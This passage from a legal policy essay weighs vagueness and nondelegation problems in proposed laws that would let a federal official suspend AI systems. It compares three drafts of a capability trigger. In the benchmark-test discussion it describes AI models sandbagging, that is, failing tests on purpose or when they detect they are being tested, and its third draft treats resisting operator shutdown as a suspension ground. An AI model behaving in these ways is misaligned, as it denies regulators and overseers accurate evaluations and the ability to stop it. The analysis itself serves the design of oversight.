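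In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law as vague. The law imposed at least 15 years in prison on certain people caught with guns if they had three earlier convictions for serious drug crimes or violent felonies. One clause counted as a violent felony any crime that involved a "serious potential risk of physical injury." To apply it, judges had to imagine the typical version of a crime and estimate its risk. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the Court did not generally doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply words like "substantial risk" to what a person actually did.

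The "match or exceed" ban could raise a similar difficulty if a jury had to imagine a typical human and a representative set of tasks. A law based on how a particular system performed on a particular test would be much easier to defend. Developers could also break the law unknowingly, because engineers often don't know what a model can do until they have trained it. Congress could reduce this unfairness by punishing only people who knew, or deliberately avoided learning, that a system had a prohibited ability.

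An agency's rules can sometimes cure a vague law, but not an unconstitutional delegation of power. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a local licensing law for shops selling drug paraphernalia, noting that officials could adopt rules to narrow an unclear law and that a business could ask them what the law meant. So if a developer complained that the Act didn't make clear what it covered, the department could respond by publishing a precise test for superintelligence. But under *Whitman*, the air quality case, that test couldn't make up for Congress's failure to give the department guidance.

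The vagueness and nondelegation doctrines also overlap. If a criminal law is unclear, prosecutors effectively decide what is a crime. Justice Gorsuch wrote in *Gundy* that the Court has used the vagueness doctrine to deal with some delegation problems, so he might object to "match or exceed" on both grounds.

### Three drafts of a capability trigger

A drafter could describe a dangerous level of ability in general words, set a score on a test, or list particular abilities. Each version below authorizes only a temporary suspension, so that the triggers are easier to compare. The first uses the sponsors' early wording:

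> The Secretary may suspend any AI system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks.

This version would not become obsolete when a new kind of system appeared, and it would be hard to evade by tuning a system to a particular benchmark. A court might well uphold it under the current legal test, because the Supreme Court has accepted broad discretion before. But it lets the Secretary choose the people, the tasks and the margin. It also treats ability itself as the danger, so a system that excelled at translation, chess and medical diagnosis could qualify even if it could not help anyone build a weapon.

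The second draft uses a time horizon like METR's:

> The Secretary shall suspend any AI system that completes at least half the tasks in the 2027 Federal Test that take a skilled person 40 hours.

If Congress identified a fixed version of the test, the Secretary would have almost nothing to decide. The draft would satisfy Gorsuch's preference for factual findings, and the word "shall" would leave the Secretary no choice about the consequence. But a fixed test would soon be out of date. METR found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons would grow from 27 hours to 40 in about two months. They would pass even a 2,000-hour limit, roughly a working year, in less than two years, and few bills become law that quickly.

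A legal limit would also reverse the usual incentive to cheat on tests. Developers normally want high benchmark scores because they help sell a model, but if a high score led to a suspension, a developer would want a low one and could train its model to refuse or fail the test's tasks. A model might also underperform without such training if it could detect that it was being tested. The sponsors' phrase about systems that someone can "easily" modify partly addresses this, because officials could retrain a copy of the model to perform as well as it can. Congress would have to set a budget for that retraining, since almost any model becomes more capable with enough of it.

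The third draft borrows its structure from the drug law in *Touby*:

> The Secretary may suspend an AI system for up to 120 days after finding, in a published decision based on test results, that the system can (1) give substantial help in making a weapon able to kill more than 50 people, or (2) prevent its operator from shutting it down. The Secretary shall consider how reliably the system does so and whether its safeguards prevent it. The developer may challenge the finding in court.

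This version is the best of the three on delegation. Congress has named the dangers, and a court can check the Secretary's reasons against the evidence. The decision does not depend on a single score, so the department can change its tests when developers learn to beat them. If a model scored poorly but company records or an outside evaluator's work suggested that it was deliberately underperforming, the department could keep investigating. The sponsors' proposed advisory board of AI experts could review the evidence, and Congress could require the Secretary to explain any disagreement with the board.

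If the public record showed exactly how a model helped design a nerve agent, it would help anyone trying to make one. Congress could let the Secretary publish the finding and a summary of the method, and give the dangerous details only to the court and to the developer's lawyers with security clearances. A judge could then still check the whole decision, although the public would see less of it.

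People would also disagree about what counts as "substantial help." A model that guides a beginner through the whole process provides it, but one that saves a trained chemist a week probably doesn't. Testers could compare people using the model with people using only the internet, but someone would still have to decide how large a difference counts as substantial. That decision is narrower than deciding whether a machine is smarter than people, and closer to the "imminent hazard" judgment that the Court accepted in *Touby*.

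The list can miss a danger that nobody has thought of. Under the third draft, for example, the Secretary could not suspend an AI system for being able to crash the banking system until Congress added that ability to the list. The first draft's general description might cover such a system if it was also good at a broad range of other tasks, but would miss one that was good only at attacking banks.
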